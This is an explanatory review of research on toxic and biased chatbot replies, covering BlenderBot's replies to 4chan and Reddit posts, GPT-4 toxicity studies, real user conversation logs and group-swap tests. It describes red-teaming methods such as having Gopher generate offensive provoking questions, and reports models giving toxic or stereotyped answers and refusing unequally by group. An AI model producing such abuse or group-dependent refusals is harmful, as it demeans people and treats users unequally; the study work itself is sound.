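Each row adds up to 100% of the exchanges. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 8.4% of the 4chan posts and TwitterBot to 7.0%. The paper's introduction says that non-toxic queries caused 5.21% of BlenderBot's toxic replies to 4chan posts, but 5.21% is the share of all exchanges in which a non-toxic query got a toxic reply. Non-toxic queries accounted for 62% of the toxic replies (5.21 / 8.38).

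That 62% makes polite posts look like the greater provocation. But about 72% of the 4chan posts were non-toxic, so they had many more chances to draw a toxic reply. A fair comparison divides the toxic replies to each kind of query by the number of queries of that kind. For BlenderBot and 4chan this gives:

rate after toxic queries = 3.17 / (3.17 + 24.98) = 11.3%

rate after non-toxic queries = 5.21 / (5.21 + 66.64) = 7.3%

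The same calculation for every row gives the following rates of toxic replies.

| Source of queries | BlenderBot, toxic queries | BlenderBot, non-toxic queries | TwitterBot, toxic queries | TwitterBot, non-toxic queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 11.3% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 3.7% |
| Reddit politics | 6.5% | 1.2% | 13.1% | 1.7% |
| Reddit worldnews | 5.0% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Reddit funny | 4.3% | 0.6% | 9.3% | 1.3% |
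| Reddit movies | 4.0% | 0.5% | 8.1% | 1.0% |

In all ten comparisons, toxic queries drew toxic replies more often than harmless queries did. With queries from Reddit, they did so about six to eight times as often. With 4chan posts, the figure was four times for TwitterBot but only about one and a half times for BlenderBot, because BlenderBot often gave toxic replies to apparently harmless posts too.

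Some of those posts were probably toxic, since Perspective misses contempt that contains no rude words. If its error rates on the 4chan posts matched those in the researchers' own check, people would find about 12% of the supposedly non-toxic posts toxic. But even if these drew toxic replies as often as the openly toxic posts did, they would account for only 1.3 of the 7.3 percentage points, so most of BlenderBot's high rate must have another cause.

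### Political subjects and political forums

Si and colleagues suggest that political content is part of the cause, and the Reddit figures partly support this. The funny forum had a higher share of toxic posts than the politics forum (18% against 16%), yet both chatbots gave more toxic replies to the politics posts. Non-toxic posts about politics drew toxic replies about twice as often as non-toxic posts about films. For both chatbots, the rate of toxic replies to the worldnews forum, which also covers politics, fell between the rates for politics and funny.

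Subject alone cannot explain the 4chan figures. 4chan's board and Reddit's politics forum both usually discuss politicians and world events, but BlenderBot gave toxic replies to non-toxic posts from 4chan six times as often as to those from Reddit. This gap between two political forums was much wider than the gap between politics and films. Something else about the 4chan posts mattered, perhaps the groups they named, their slang or their assumptions.

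The 4chan queries may also have been unfamiliar to the chatbots. Both chatbots were trained on the archive of comments that the Reddit queries came from, so their training data may have included many of those posts, but 4chan's vocabulary was much less familiar. Si and colleagues speculate that a rare word can push a small model into nearly random output, some of which is abusive. They also replaced links in the 4chan posts, but not in the Reddit ones, with a placeholder that the chatbots are unlikely to have seen in training. They did not test whether the vocabulary or the placeholder affected the replies.

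Other harmless text drew toxic replies much less often. Later in the study, the researchers sent 3,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts to each of three more chatbots: two larger versions of BlenderBot, and DialoGPT, a Microsoft model trained on Reddit. Each chatbot gave between one and seven toxic replies (0.03% to 0.23%). Polite small talk drew toxic replies 0.71% of the time from both BlenderBots and never from DialoGPT. The 7.3% therefore describes how one small chatbot responded to text from one forum, and it is a poor estimate of how often a polite question got a toxic reply, even in 2022.

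### Questions, topics and opening words

Si and colleagues examined the non-toxic 4chan posts that had drawn toxic replies from BlenderBot. The most frequent words in these posts concerned race, gender and politics. Many of the most frequent three-word sequences looked like parts of questions, as did many of the posts' endings. The researchers concluded that questions, and queries on subjects such as race, are more likely to draw toxic replies.

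This conclusion needs a comparison that the paper doesn't make. How much a question raises the risk depends on how common questions are among all the non-toxic posts:

P(toxic reply | question) / P(toxic reply) = P(question | toxic reply) / P(question)

The paper counts questions among the posts that drew toxic replies but not among the rest of the million posts, so this count can't show whether questions are riskier than statements. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 40% of the posts that drew toxic replies were questions. If 20% of all the posts were questions, a question was twice as likely as the average post to draw a toxic reply. If 40% were questions, they were no more likely than statements to draw one, and if 60% were, they were less likely.

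The word counts have the same problem. People on a politics board often write about race and politicians, so words about those topics would top the list in any sample of their posts. The comparison between Reddit forums is better evidence about topics because it includes the posts that got civil replies. The idea about questions may still be right, since someone who asks about a group is asking for the chatbot's opinion of that group, but these counts cannot confirm it.

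The researchers also sorted the same posts into 100 clusters by meaning and plotted each cluster's average query score against its average reply score. Reply scores tended to rise as query scores fell, which they took to suggest that chatbots could be more toxic when the query is less toxic. The rates calculated above show the opposite in every row.

The two results are compatible because the plot leaves out every civil reply. It shows how high Perspective scored the toxic replies, but not how often a query draws one. Suppose that 1,000 neutral posts scoring 0.1 draw 10 toxic replies with an average score of 0.8, 1,000 edgy posts scoring 0.4 draw 100 toxic replies with an average score of 0.6, and every other reply scores 0.1. Among the toxic replies, those to neutral posts have the higher average score. But the edgy posts are ten times as likely to draw a toxic reply, and their replies average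 0.150 overall, compared with 0.107 for the neutral posts.

Selection does not entirely explain the pattern. If query and reply scores were unrelated, keeping only low query scores and high reply scores would leave them unrelated, so something probably does link them within the selected posts. One possible link is that Perspective tends to score text higher when it names a group. A neutral question about a minority would then have a low score and a reply that repeats the group's name a high one. The pattern may also be weak. The paper prints twelve examples from four clusters, and these show the opposite relation. The cluster with the mildest queries (0.07 on average) has the mildest replies (0.70), and the cluster with the harshest queries (0.39) has the harshest replies (0.88). Twelve chosen examples are weak evidence, but it is odd that they do not show the inverse relation.

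The researchers ran one test of openings with a proper comparison. Starting machine-written queries with common three-word openings raised the share of exchanges in which TwitterBot gave a toxic reply to a non-toxic query, from 23.5% to 32.6%. But common two-word openings lowered it to 19.6%, which is hard to explain if question-like openings are what matters.

The paper lists only 8 of the 30 three-word openings as triggers of toxic replies. Several of these name the 4chan board or a politician, so they change the query's subject as well as its form. The queries also became much more alike, with their similarity score rising from 0.41 to 0.62, so thousands of them may provide little more evidence than a few dozen different ones. The result is good evidence that a few particular openings triggered toxic replies from TwitterBot, but much weaker evidence about opening words in general.

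### GPT-4 and everyday requests

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) examines when an ordinary user might encounter toxic language from GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The researchers scored 52,002 requests and GPT-4's replies from Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection that includes requests for recipes, poems, translations and computer code. Only 13 of the replies, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

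Even those 13 contain no clear case of an unprovoked insult from GPT-4. Some of the requests asked for something abusive or rude, such as an aggressive conversation between two people. Most of the others were questions about language whose answers had to contain unpleasant words, such as a request for a synonym of "stupid".

Better models surely account for part of the difference between one in 4,000 and BlenderBot's 8.4%, but the queries also changed. GPT-4's lower rate comes from the Alpaca requests, which a language model wrote and which are unusually clean. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran several collections through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 0.01% of the Alpaca requests and 6.05% of what real users had typed to ChatGPT.

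Toxicity scores varied somewhat with the type of task, averaging 0.036 for replies to creative writing requests, 0.023 for requests for information and 0.018 for coding questions. The creative writing average is twice the coding average, but hardly anyone would call a text with a score of 0.036 toxic. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe creative writing as up to twice as likely to produce toxic replies. A story with an argument in it will score slightly higher than an explanation of photosynthesis, and such differences could account for the whole gap.

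The correlation between the toxicity of requests and the toxicity of replies was 0.335, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The request's score therefore accounts for about 11% of the variation in the reply's score (0.335 squared). The correlation was strongest for information requests (0.416) and translation (0.392) and weakest for recommendations (0.180).

Even a strong correlation between the toxicity of requests and replies would be weak evidence that chatbots copy a user's tone, because a faithful translation of a rude sentence is also rude. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a request's toxicity score is an unreliable guide to the reply's, which seems right for requests like those they studied. But almost all the scores were close to zero, and a narrow range weakens correlations, so the relation could be stronger among queries that include real abuse.

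The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly for insults, in 20 different ways. It complied every time, while the older GPT-3.5 answered only 86% of the requests. GPT-4's replies had an average toxicity score of 0.478. It refused when the researchers added an identifiable group to the request, such as a nationality or gay people.

GPT-4's refusals reverse the older pattern. Posts that drew abuse from BlenderBot often named groups, but GPT-4 refused to write an insult when the request named a group. An average over all toxic queries would hide this difference. A developer can train a model to refuse one kind of request firmly without changing how it responds to similar kinds, so results about a particular wording may not hold for the next generation of chatbots.

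Asking for a longer reply seemed to reduce toxicity slightly. The average Perspective score fell from 0.478 to 0.382 when the request for an insult specified about 500 words. To check whether length alone affects the scores, the researchers repeated each short reply 25 times, and the scores rose slightly.

### Was GPT-4 ruder in German?

Zhang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was up to twice as toxic in German and Portuguese as in other languages, and advised users of those two languages to be careful. They translated their requests into 17 languages besides English and scored the replies in each. As a check, they had GPT-3.5 translate the replies into English and scored them again. They put the English replies through the same step, which paraphrased them.

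| Language | Insult requests, reply as written | Insult requests, reply put into English | Ten most toxic requests, reply as written | Ten most toxic requests, reply put into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.602 | 0.395 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Portuguese | 0.526 | 0.382 | 0.420 | 0.382 |
| French | 0.427 | 0.410 | 0.342 | 0.481 |
| English | 0.406 | 0.387 | 0.421 | 0.251 |

On the 20 insult requests, German replies scored 0.196 higher for toxicity than English ones before translation, but only 0.008 higher after being translated into English. Portuguese replies also scored higher than English ones before translation, but not after. Either Perspective scores the same content higher in German and Portuguese, or the translation removed some of the toxicity.

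Two other studies suggest that Perspective scores similar content differently depending on the language. *Toxic Bias* compared German tweets about Covid vaccines with their English translations and found a median score of 0.132 for the German and 0.012 for the English. Softening by the translator could in principle explain that result too, but it cannot explain the one in *From One to Many* (2024), which translated 50 hateful English sentences into German and Portuguese. Average scores were higher in both languages than in English, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in the original. A translator that softened the sentences should have lowered the scores.

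The results are less clear for the ten requests that had drawn the most toxic replies. On these, the gap between German and English widened after translation, from 0.035 to 0.106, mainly because the English average fell from 0.421 to 0.251 when GPT-3.5 only paraphrased the replies. The French average rose from 0.342 to 0.481 and became the highest of any language. With ten requests, two or three replies can cause a shift of this size. The experiment leaves no good reason to think that GPT-4 was much ruder to Germans.

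### Prompts for base and instruction-tuned models

Training affects how readily a model continues toxic text with more toxicity. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* measured this in January 2026 on seven open models, using toxic and non-toxic sentence openings from DecodingTrust, a public test set. Two of the models came in both base and instruction-tuned versions, so the versions can be compared directly. The percentages are the paper's "toxicity probability".

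| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 79.26% | 4.67% |

Instruction tuning lowered every figure, with the largest proportional drop on harmless prompts, where the Llama figure fell to an eighth. Toxic openings still had a large effect on the tuned versions. The test is especially hard for a base model, because the most likely continuation of an abusive half-sentence is more abuse.

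How bad 98.75% is depends on what it measures, which the paper doesn't make clear. It defines toxicity probability as the average toxicity score of the replies, written as a percentage, but it also gives the base Llama model a maximum score of 0.84, and an average cannot be higher than the maximum. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), which uses the toxic half of the same test set, has the more usual definition, the probability of a continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

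Many studies count a prompt as producing toxicity if at least one of 25 continuations is toxic. If the table's figures were calculated this way, they exaggerate how often a single reply is toxic. Assuming every prompt carries the same risk p, 1 − (1 − p)²⁵ = 0.9875 gives a p of about 16% for the base Llama model, and the tuned version's 62.79% gives about 4%. The comparison between versions still holds, since the researchers presumably measured both in the same way, but quoting the percentages as rates per reply could be misleading.

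The paper mainly examined which words in a prompt lead to toxic output. The authors used only prompts whose replies scored 0.8 or more, and applied a method called layered integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to the reply. Roughly, the method gradually replaces the prompt with a blank and tracks how the output responds to each word along the way. Nouns made up 25% of the words with a large contribution, verbs 14% and adjectives 12%. The authors conclude that nouns, especially names of people and groups, are strong triggers.

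As with the 4chan posts, there is no baseline, because the paper doesn't report what share of all the words in the prompts were nouns. Nouns are among the most common kinds of word in any English text. If they also made up about 25% of all the words in the prompts, they were no more influential than other words.

A second conclusion, that short, forceful sentences built around a verb encourage toxicity, has a further problem. It relies on how often the influential words were the "root" of a sentence, which is normally its main verb. The paper reports about 10,000 roots but only about 3,300 verbs among the influential words in prompts, so most of the roots cannot have been verbs. The grammar software probably received fragments instead of whole sentences, and a one-word fragment is always its own root, whatever its part of speech.

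Results on small recent models also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) ran 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each and found that 0.6% of one model's replies were toxic. As a stress test, *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) gave instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. Between 34% and 40% of the replies were toxic. The studies used different models, but a difference of about sixtyfold is probably due more to the prompts.

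### What people really type

Since 2023, researchers have collected real queries as well as using substitutes such as forum posts and test prompts. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and gathered about a million between April 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05% of the users' messages and 5.18% of the replies. Both rates are far higher than one in 4,000, but 88.5% of the flagged messages were sexual, which is different from being rude. A free service that required no account may also have especially attracted people who wanted such content.

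The share of flagged replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's model that month. Users' messages were flagged more often than the chatbot's replies from then on, whereas the replies had been flagged more often in April and May. This drop is better evidence of improvement than a comparison between studies because the service and the classifier stayed the same, although the users and their requests may have changed.

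Counts of flagged replies don't show whether the user or the model introduced the toxicity, so Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 highly toxic conversations from a collection made in 2023, mostly with small and lightly moderated models. They traced how each conversation had led to its most toxic message. Users had usually demanded the toxic content or strongly provoked it. Sometimes a user had only hinted, for example by asking for funnier suggestions on a wartime subject, and the model produced the offensive content. Toxic replies without any prompting were very rare, and the few that the researchers found followed confusing requests.

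Hints are the most relevant cases for framing, because a civil reply would have satisfied the user equally well. Automatic filters are also most likely to miss these cases when checking the user's messages. The researchers disagreed with the moderation service on 8% of the conversations, so some doubt remained about what was toxic even after careful reading.

In later conversations with commercial chatbots, toxic messages and toxic replies also tend to occur together. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public, the latest from October 2025. OpenAI's classifier flagged 3.2% of the replies, ranging from 1.8% for Perplexity to 6.3% for Grok. A second classifier, Detoxify, flagged 1.6%. The ranking of the chatbots depends on the classifier. Claude had the highest rate on Detoxify, at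 6.4%, but was close to the average on OpenAI's classifier, at 3.1%. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations.

Yan and colleagues correlated the average toxicity of the user's messages in each conversation with that of the replies. The correlation was between 0.45 and 0.66 on every service with both classifiers. These are rank correlations, which compare only the order of the conversations, so differences between two harmless chats count as much as differences between a harmless chat and an abusive one. When the scores themselves are correlated, ChatGPT's figure drops from 0.66 to 0.30 with Detoxify, close to the 0.335 that Zhang and colleagues found for GPT-4, but only from 0.63 to 0.53 with OpenAI's classifier. The association is solid, but its strength depends on the classifier and the kind of correlation.

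Yan and colleagues say that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies, but their data also fit other explanations. If a user asks for a violent story and gets one, both the request and the reply will score high for toxicity, even if the chatbot has not become ruder. Both sides of a conversation about racism may score high because the conversation names groups. Averaging scores over a whole conversation also loses the order of events, so a user who lost patience with an offensive chatbot would look the same as a user who provoked it. Given what Schneider and colleagues found in the older conversations, plain requests for toxic content probably explain a good part of the association.

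Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 public exchanges from spring 2025 in which people on X, formerly Twitter, called on the platform's chatbot, Grok. Politics was a subject in 38% of the exchanges. Of the messages to Grok, 54% asked for information or for a check on whether something was true. Only 0.4% were harassment, whereas 28% of the posts sent to BlenderBot in the 4chan experiment were toxic.

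Harassment and toxicity are different measures. A person can ask "is this true?" about a hateful post, and the query then includes the hateful text. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied a larger collection of Grok's conversations and found that some users got toxic replies through their tone or by asking Grok to play a character. Neither collection is a random sample of private chatbot queries, most of which have nothing to do with an ongoing argument.

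## Experiments that change only the group named

Unlike collections of forum posts, a *group-swap test* can separate the effect of a group's name from that of a post's subject, slang and mood. The experimenter writes a question with a gap, such as "What do ___ like to do at weekends?", fills the gap with one group after another and compares the replies.

Let R(t, g) be the toxicity rate of the replies when group g fills the gap in template t. With T templates, the average effect of naming group A instead of group B is:

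effect = (1/T) × Σ [R(t, A) − R(t, B)]

Each template is used with both groups, so its subject, grammar and politeness cannot explain a difference in toxicity between the two sets of replies. If there are enough replies to rule out chance, the group name must be the cause.

Swapping a name also changes the wording, however, and language models react to small changes in wording even when the meaning stays the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender and reworded one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1%. They also reanalysed an earlier study of medical advice and found an effect larger than a paraphrase would produce in only 5 of 120 tests, when chance alone would give about six at the usual 5% threshold.

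The same method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so a real effect can stand out from the noise. Random reactions to wording push replies in both directions and partly cancel out over many templates, but a consistent reaction to a particular word does not. If a chatbot handles rare words badly, it will treat a little-known religion worse in every template, and the experimenter needs to try several names for the same group to find out whether the name is the cause.

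Some sentences also don't make sense for every group. HateCheck, a set of sentences for testing hate-speech classifiers, has 553 templates that name a group. Only 421 of them make sense for all seven of its groups and keep the same correct label, according to *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026). Most of the others concern reclaimed slurs, which are specific to particular groups. Group-swap tests have to leave such sentences out, so these tests reveal little about abuse that is specific to one group.

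### Ten thousand group names

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a very large early test that changed only the group named in the query. They tested Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model made to behave like a chatbot by a hand-written text placed before each conversation.

Earlier researchers chose in advance which groups a model might treat badly. Perez and colleagues expected to miss some groups if they did the same, so they had the language model Gopher suggest them. They started with 31 protected groups, drawn partly from US anti-discrimination law, and showed Gopher five at a time under a heading about groups that deserve equal respect. Gopher continued each list, and they collected 10,000 different group names.

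They produced the questions in a similar way. They took 20 offensive questions that people had written to provoke a chatbot, replaced the group named in each with a placeholder, and had Gopher generate more in the same style until they had 100,000 templates. A classifier then labeled each reply as offensive or not, based on both the question and the reply.

The share of offensive replies varied considerably between groups and was higher for majority groups. The chatbot often talked offensively about white men, cis white women (white women who are not transgender) and Caucasians. It talked favourably about Jains, Sufi Muslims and people with strong moral values.

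Perez and colleagues think the chatbot's hand-written instructions led it to prefer minority groups whose values matched those in the instructions. They suggest adding a sample conversation that treats a majority and a minority group with equal respect. Their explanation is plausible for a base model, but confirming it would require a second run with different instructions.

Searching through thousands of names also turns up extreme results by luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot replies offensively 10% of the time whichever group is in the question, and that a researcher collects 100 replies for each of 10,000 groups. The highest rate for any group would be about 23% and the lowest about 1%. Testing the extreme groups again with new questions would show which differences are real. Some of the names in the study were useless, such as "gnomes" and "people who like brunch".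 Perez and colleagues recommend the method only for finding possible biases that people then check.

### The question matters as well as the group

The templates also differed greatly in how often they drew offensive replies. The most effective ones did so over half the time, compared with 3.7% for half a million ordinary conversation-opening questions in another part of the study. Many of the effective templates contained a hateful premise, which the chatbot accepted, or led it to make an offensive joke. Others drew abuse tailored to the group, so their effect depended on which group was named.

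Statisticians call this an interaction. The template and the group are separate factors, and the effect of one can depend on the other, as in this invented example of toxicity rates:

| Question | Accountants | Bakers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What do ___ do all day?" | 2% | 4% | −2 points |
| "Why do people laugh at ___?" | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

interaction = (30 − 10) − (2 − 4) = 22 points

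The average gap is 9 points, which is wrong for both questions. In a larger test, the gap depends on the mix of templates. If a share w of them resembles the second question and the rest resemble the first, then:

average gap = 20w − 2(1 − w) = 22w − 2 points

The chatbot appears ruder about bakers when fewer than 1 in 11 templates are loaded, and ruder about accountants when more than 1 in 11 are. Two careful researchers using different mixes of templates could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. All the templates in the Gopher experiment came from hostile questions, so that chatbot's harshness toward majority groups may not extend to neutral questions.

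### Why rankings of chatbots change

The choice of questions can also change which chatbot looks most discriminatory. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) repeated the Gopher method with seven different models as question writers. Each model wrote 1,000 templates. The team put women in the gap and sent the questions to four small chatbots. Llama3-8B had the weakest protection against offensive replies across all seven sets, but it looked like the fairest of the four when tested only with Mistral-7B's questions.

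Mistral-7B was a reasonable choice for writing the questions, so a company could have used it in good faith and selected the worst chatbot. Zollo and colleagues recommend combining several ways of producing questions. Even that may not produce a stable ranking, because two of Google's Gemma models swapped ranks when the questions came during a conversation instead of at the start.

Their test also had no comparison group. It measured how often chatbots were toxic about women, not whether they treated women worse than men. Suppose one chatbot gives toxic replies to 6% of questions about women and 6% of those about men, and another gives them to 4% and 1%. The second is less toxic about women but more discriminatory, and a test that names only women would rank it as fairer.

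A benchmark's prompts can get different toxicity scores by gender before any chatbot replies. The TrustGPT benchmark tells a model that it is male or female and asks it to say something negative in an everyday situation. In the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 100 of these prompts for each gender with Perspective's identity-attack attribute. The median was about 0.27 for the female prompts and 0.18 for the male ones. In one pair that differed only in the word for the gender, the scores were 0.36 and 0.28. The survey describes the female version as eliciting more toxicity, but the scores only measure how Perspective rates the wording of the prompts and don't show how a chatbot would reply.

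The difference can still distort a ranking, because some chatbots repeat more of the prompt than others. A chatbot that begins its replies with "As a woman, I..." could show a larger gender gap than an equally polite one that answers directly.

A model's settings can also change how chatbots rank by bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly models associate groups with stereotyped traits, for example race with guilt. Without step-by-step reasoning, Claude had a higher bias score (0.589) than Gemini (0.519) and GPT (0.413). With reasoning, Claude's score fell to 0.181 and GPT's to 0.130, but Gemini's fell only to 0.491, which made it the highest of the three. A ranking of chatbots by bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the questions, the groups compared and the settings.

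### Unequal refusals

In recent instruction-tuned models, changing the group named in a prompt seldom turns a civil reply into an abusive one. It mainly affects which hostile requests the model refuses and, when the request is ordinary, the tone of the reply, the advice it offers and the social roles it assigns to people.

Unequal refusals can produce a gap in toxicity even if a model's answers are equally harsh about every group:

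toxicity rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of toxic replies among the requests answered

Suppose a model refuses 80% of hostile requests about group A and 60% of those about group B, and in both cases half of its answers are toxic. Its toxicity rate is then 10% for group A and 20% for group B.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, combined 800 templates with 41 groups to make 32,800 requests for harmful text about a group. They measured how often GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused. The models refused most often when the target was transgender people, Mexicans or Jews, and least often when it was Americans, Canadians, French people, Taoists, men or women. GPT-4o's refusal rates, however, showed no statistically significant difference between genders.

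When a request combined a group the models usually protected with one they protected less, they generally refused about as often as for the more protected group alone. Replacing "Jews" with "Jewish people" made no significant difference, which is some evidence that the models were reacting to the group rather than the particular word.

The refusal figures are fairly reliable, because the software that sorted the replies had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 98% for refusals. It was much worse at separating full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer, scoring about 55% for each.

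Majority groups therefore tended to fare worse in this experiment, as they did with Gopher, but for a different reason. Gopher answered hostile questions with hostile statements of its own, whereas these models wrote hostile text on request and refused more often for some groups than for others. Khorramrouz and Levy argue that safeguards should judge the content and intent of a request instead of the group it names. A developer could reply that hostile text does more harm when its targets already face violence, which might justify extra caution. The study did not measure how much harm the text would do to each group, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

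### Different tone and different advice

Ordinary requests produce subtler differences. For *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote 407 realistic questions, each in versions that differed only in the sex, race or religion mentioned. Many of the questions mention the user's own group. One asks for an email proposing how a company's three founders should divide its shares. Grok-4 gave a male founder 40% and the final say on important matters, but gave a female founder an equal third and responsibility for team building and investor relations.

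For each version of a question, the researchers collected three replies from each of nine models. A judge model then compared the versions and rated the bias from 1 (none) to 5 (strong). These are the average ratings for five of the models:

| Model | Sex | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.63 |
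| Grok-4 | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.95 | 1.94 | 1.60 |

The averages are low, although the test should exaggerate bias. The researchers used an automated search to find questions that drew biased answers from six other models, and kept the most successful ones. The uncertainty on each score is between 0.05 and 0.09, so GPT-5's lead over Claude on sex could be chance, but its lead over Grok-4 is too large to be chance.

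Over 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. The rate for any single model could be much lower. If the models erred independently and equally often, each would need to give a biased answer only about 11% of the time, since 1 − 0.89⁹ ≈ 0.65. The models probably share weaknesses, which would make the true average higher than 11%.

For questions about sex, the most common biases included changes in tone, assumptions about taste and stereotyped roles. The study's overall score, which combines bias with factors such as relevance and refusals, fell by about 40% when typical first names replaced labels such as "male" and "female". Users seldom state their sex or race outright, so the version with names is probably closer to everyday use.

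How the models rank again depends on the test. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) varied who tells a joke and who it is about. The teller's identity had little effect on Grok in most pairings but often had a large effect on DeepSeek. In the test by Staab and colleagues, however, DeepSeek had lower bias scores than Grok for sex and race. The two studies may have used different versions of the models.

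Training may encourage chatbots to tailor their answers to groups. Developers often train them with a reward model, a program that scores replies in place of human judges. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) had one such program score the same replies under pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. On average, the program scored a reply slightly higher when it was paired with the prompt that had produced it. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write differently for different groups, even where the group should make no difference.

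### Stereotypes without abusive words

Some stereotyping shows up only across many replies. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) had 23 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, write about 650,000 short stories. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, such as religion or income, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview. The model made up everything else.

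The researchers then looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often. They used a ratio called lift:

lift(a, b) = P(character has b | prompt specifies a) / P(character has b)

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 30% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The study kept associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in the UK rated them, and an association counted as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforced a harmful stereotype.

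Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all of them placed non-binary characters in the arts. A classifier that scores replies one at a time would miss these stereotypes, because a single story about a Jewish banker can be entirely friendly and the pattern appears only across many stories.

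More capable models did no better. A Claude Opus model scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of whether models rely on stereotypes, so such tests can now hardly distinguish the best models. Le Jeune and colleagues found that telling models to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

### Tests outside English

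*From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) tested six older models on 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. For each post, a model chose ten times between a stereotyped version and one that reversed the stereotype. The score was 0 for an even split and 1 if the model always chose the same version. Average scores rose from 0.250 in English to 0.319 in German.

However, a model that chose at random would average 0.246, because ten random choices seldom split evenly. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below that in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, so the test gives little sign that they had consistent preferences. A model can also score high by always rejecting the stereotype. The posts also differed between languages, so their subjects could explain the higher German scores.

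The stories collected by Le Jeune and colleagues allow a better comparison, because native speakers translated the same prompts into all ten languages. The number of harmful associations varied only modestly between languages, but their content changed a good deal. About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages. In English, models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. Models linked rural life with illiteracy almost only in languages that they associated with developing countries. They also tended to produce more harmful associations about a group when writing in a language whose speakers include that group as a protected minority. All the raters lived in the UK, so they may have missed stereotypes that would be obvious to readers of Hindi or Arabic.

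## Experiments that change the wording of political and other questions

A group-swap test changes one name in a sentence. Researchers can change any other word in the same way, which helps them find which part of a long prompt led to a bad reply. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (January 2026), Goethals, Provost and Sedoc turn this idea into a systematic search. They hide words in a prompt, collect many replies and look for the smallest change that makes an unwanted trait less common.

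### Hiding words one at a time

Because the same prompt can produce different replies, the search scores a prompt by the share of N replies in which a classifier detects the trait. For toxicity, this score is the toxicity rate.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the original prompt N times and calculate its score. Stop if the score is not above a chosen threshold.
2. Replace one word with underscores, run the altered prompt N times and record the new score. Do this for every word.
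3. List each word that takes the score below the threshold when it alone is hidden.
4. Combine the remaining words into pairs and then larger sets, and test these in the same way. Skip any set that contains a smaller set already on the list.
5. Stop after five results or 60 seconds.

Each explanation is a set of words that lowers the score enough only when all of them are hidden. One prompt can have several explanations.

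To study toxicity, Goethals and colleagues ran their 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts 100 times each on the base versions of two small open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion). Most prompts never produced toxic text. The researchers searched for explanations only for the prompts that produced it most often, using a threshold of 5 toxic texts in 100 runs.

One of these prompts was an unfinished sentence about a news site's article praising the Confederate flag. Llama continued it with toxic text 9 times in 100 and OLMo 6 times. Hiding "Confederate" reduced OLMo's count to 0, which is easy to understand. But hiding "Under", the first word of the sentence, reduced Llama's count to 0.

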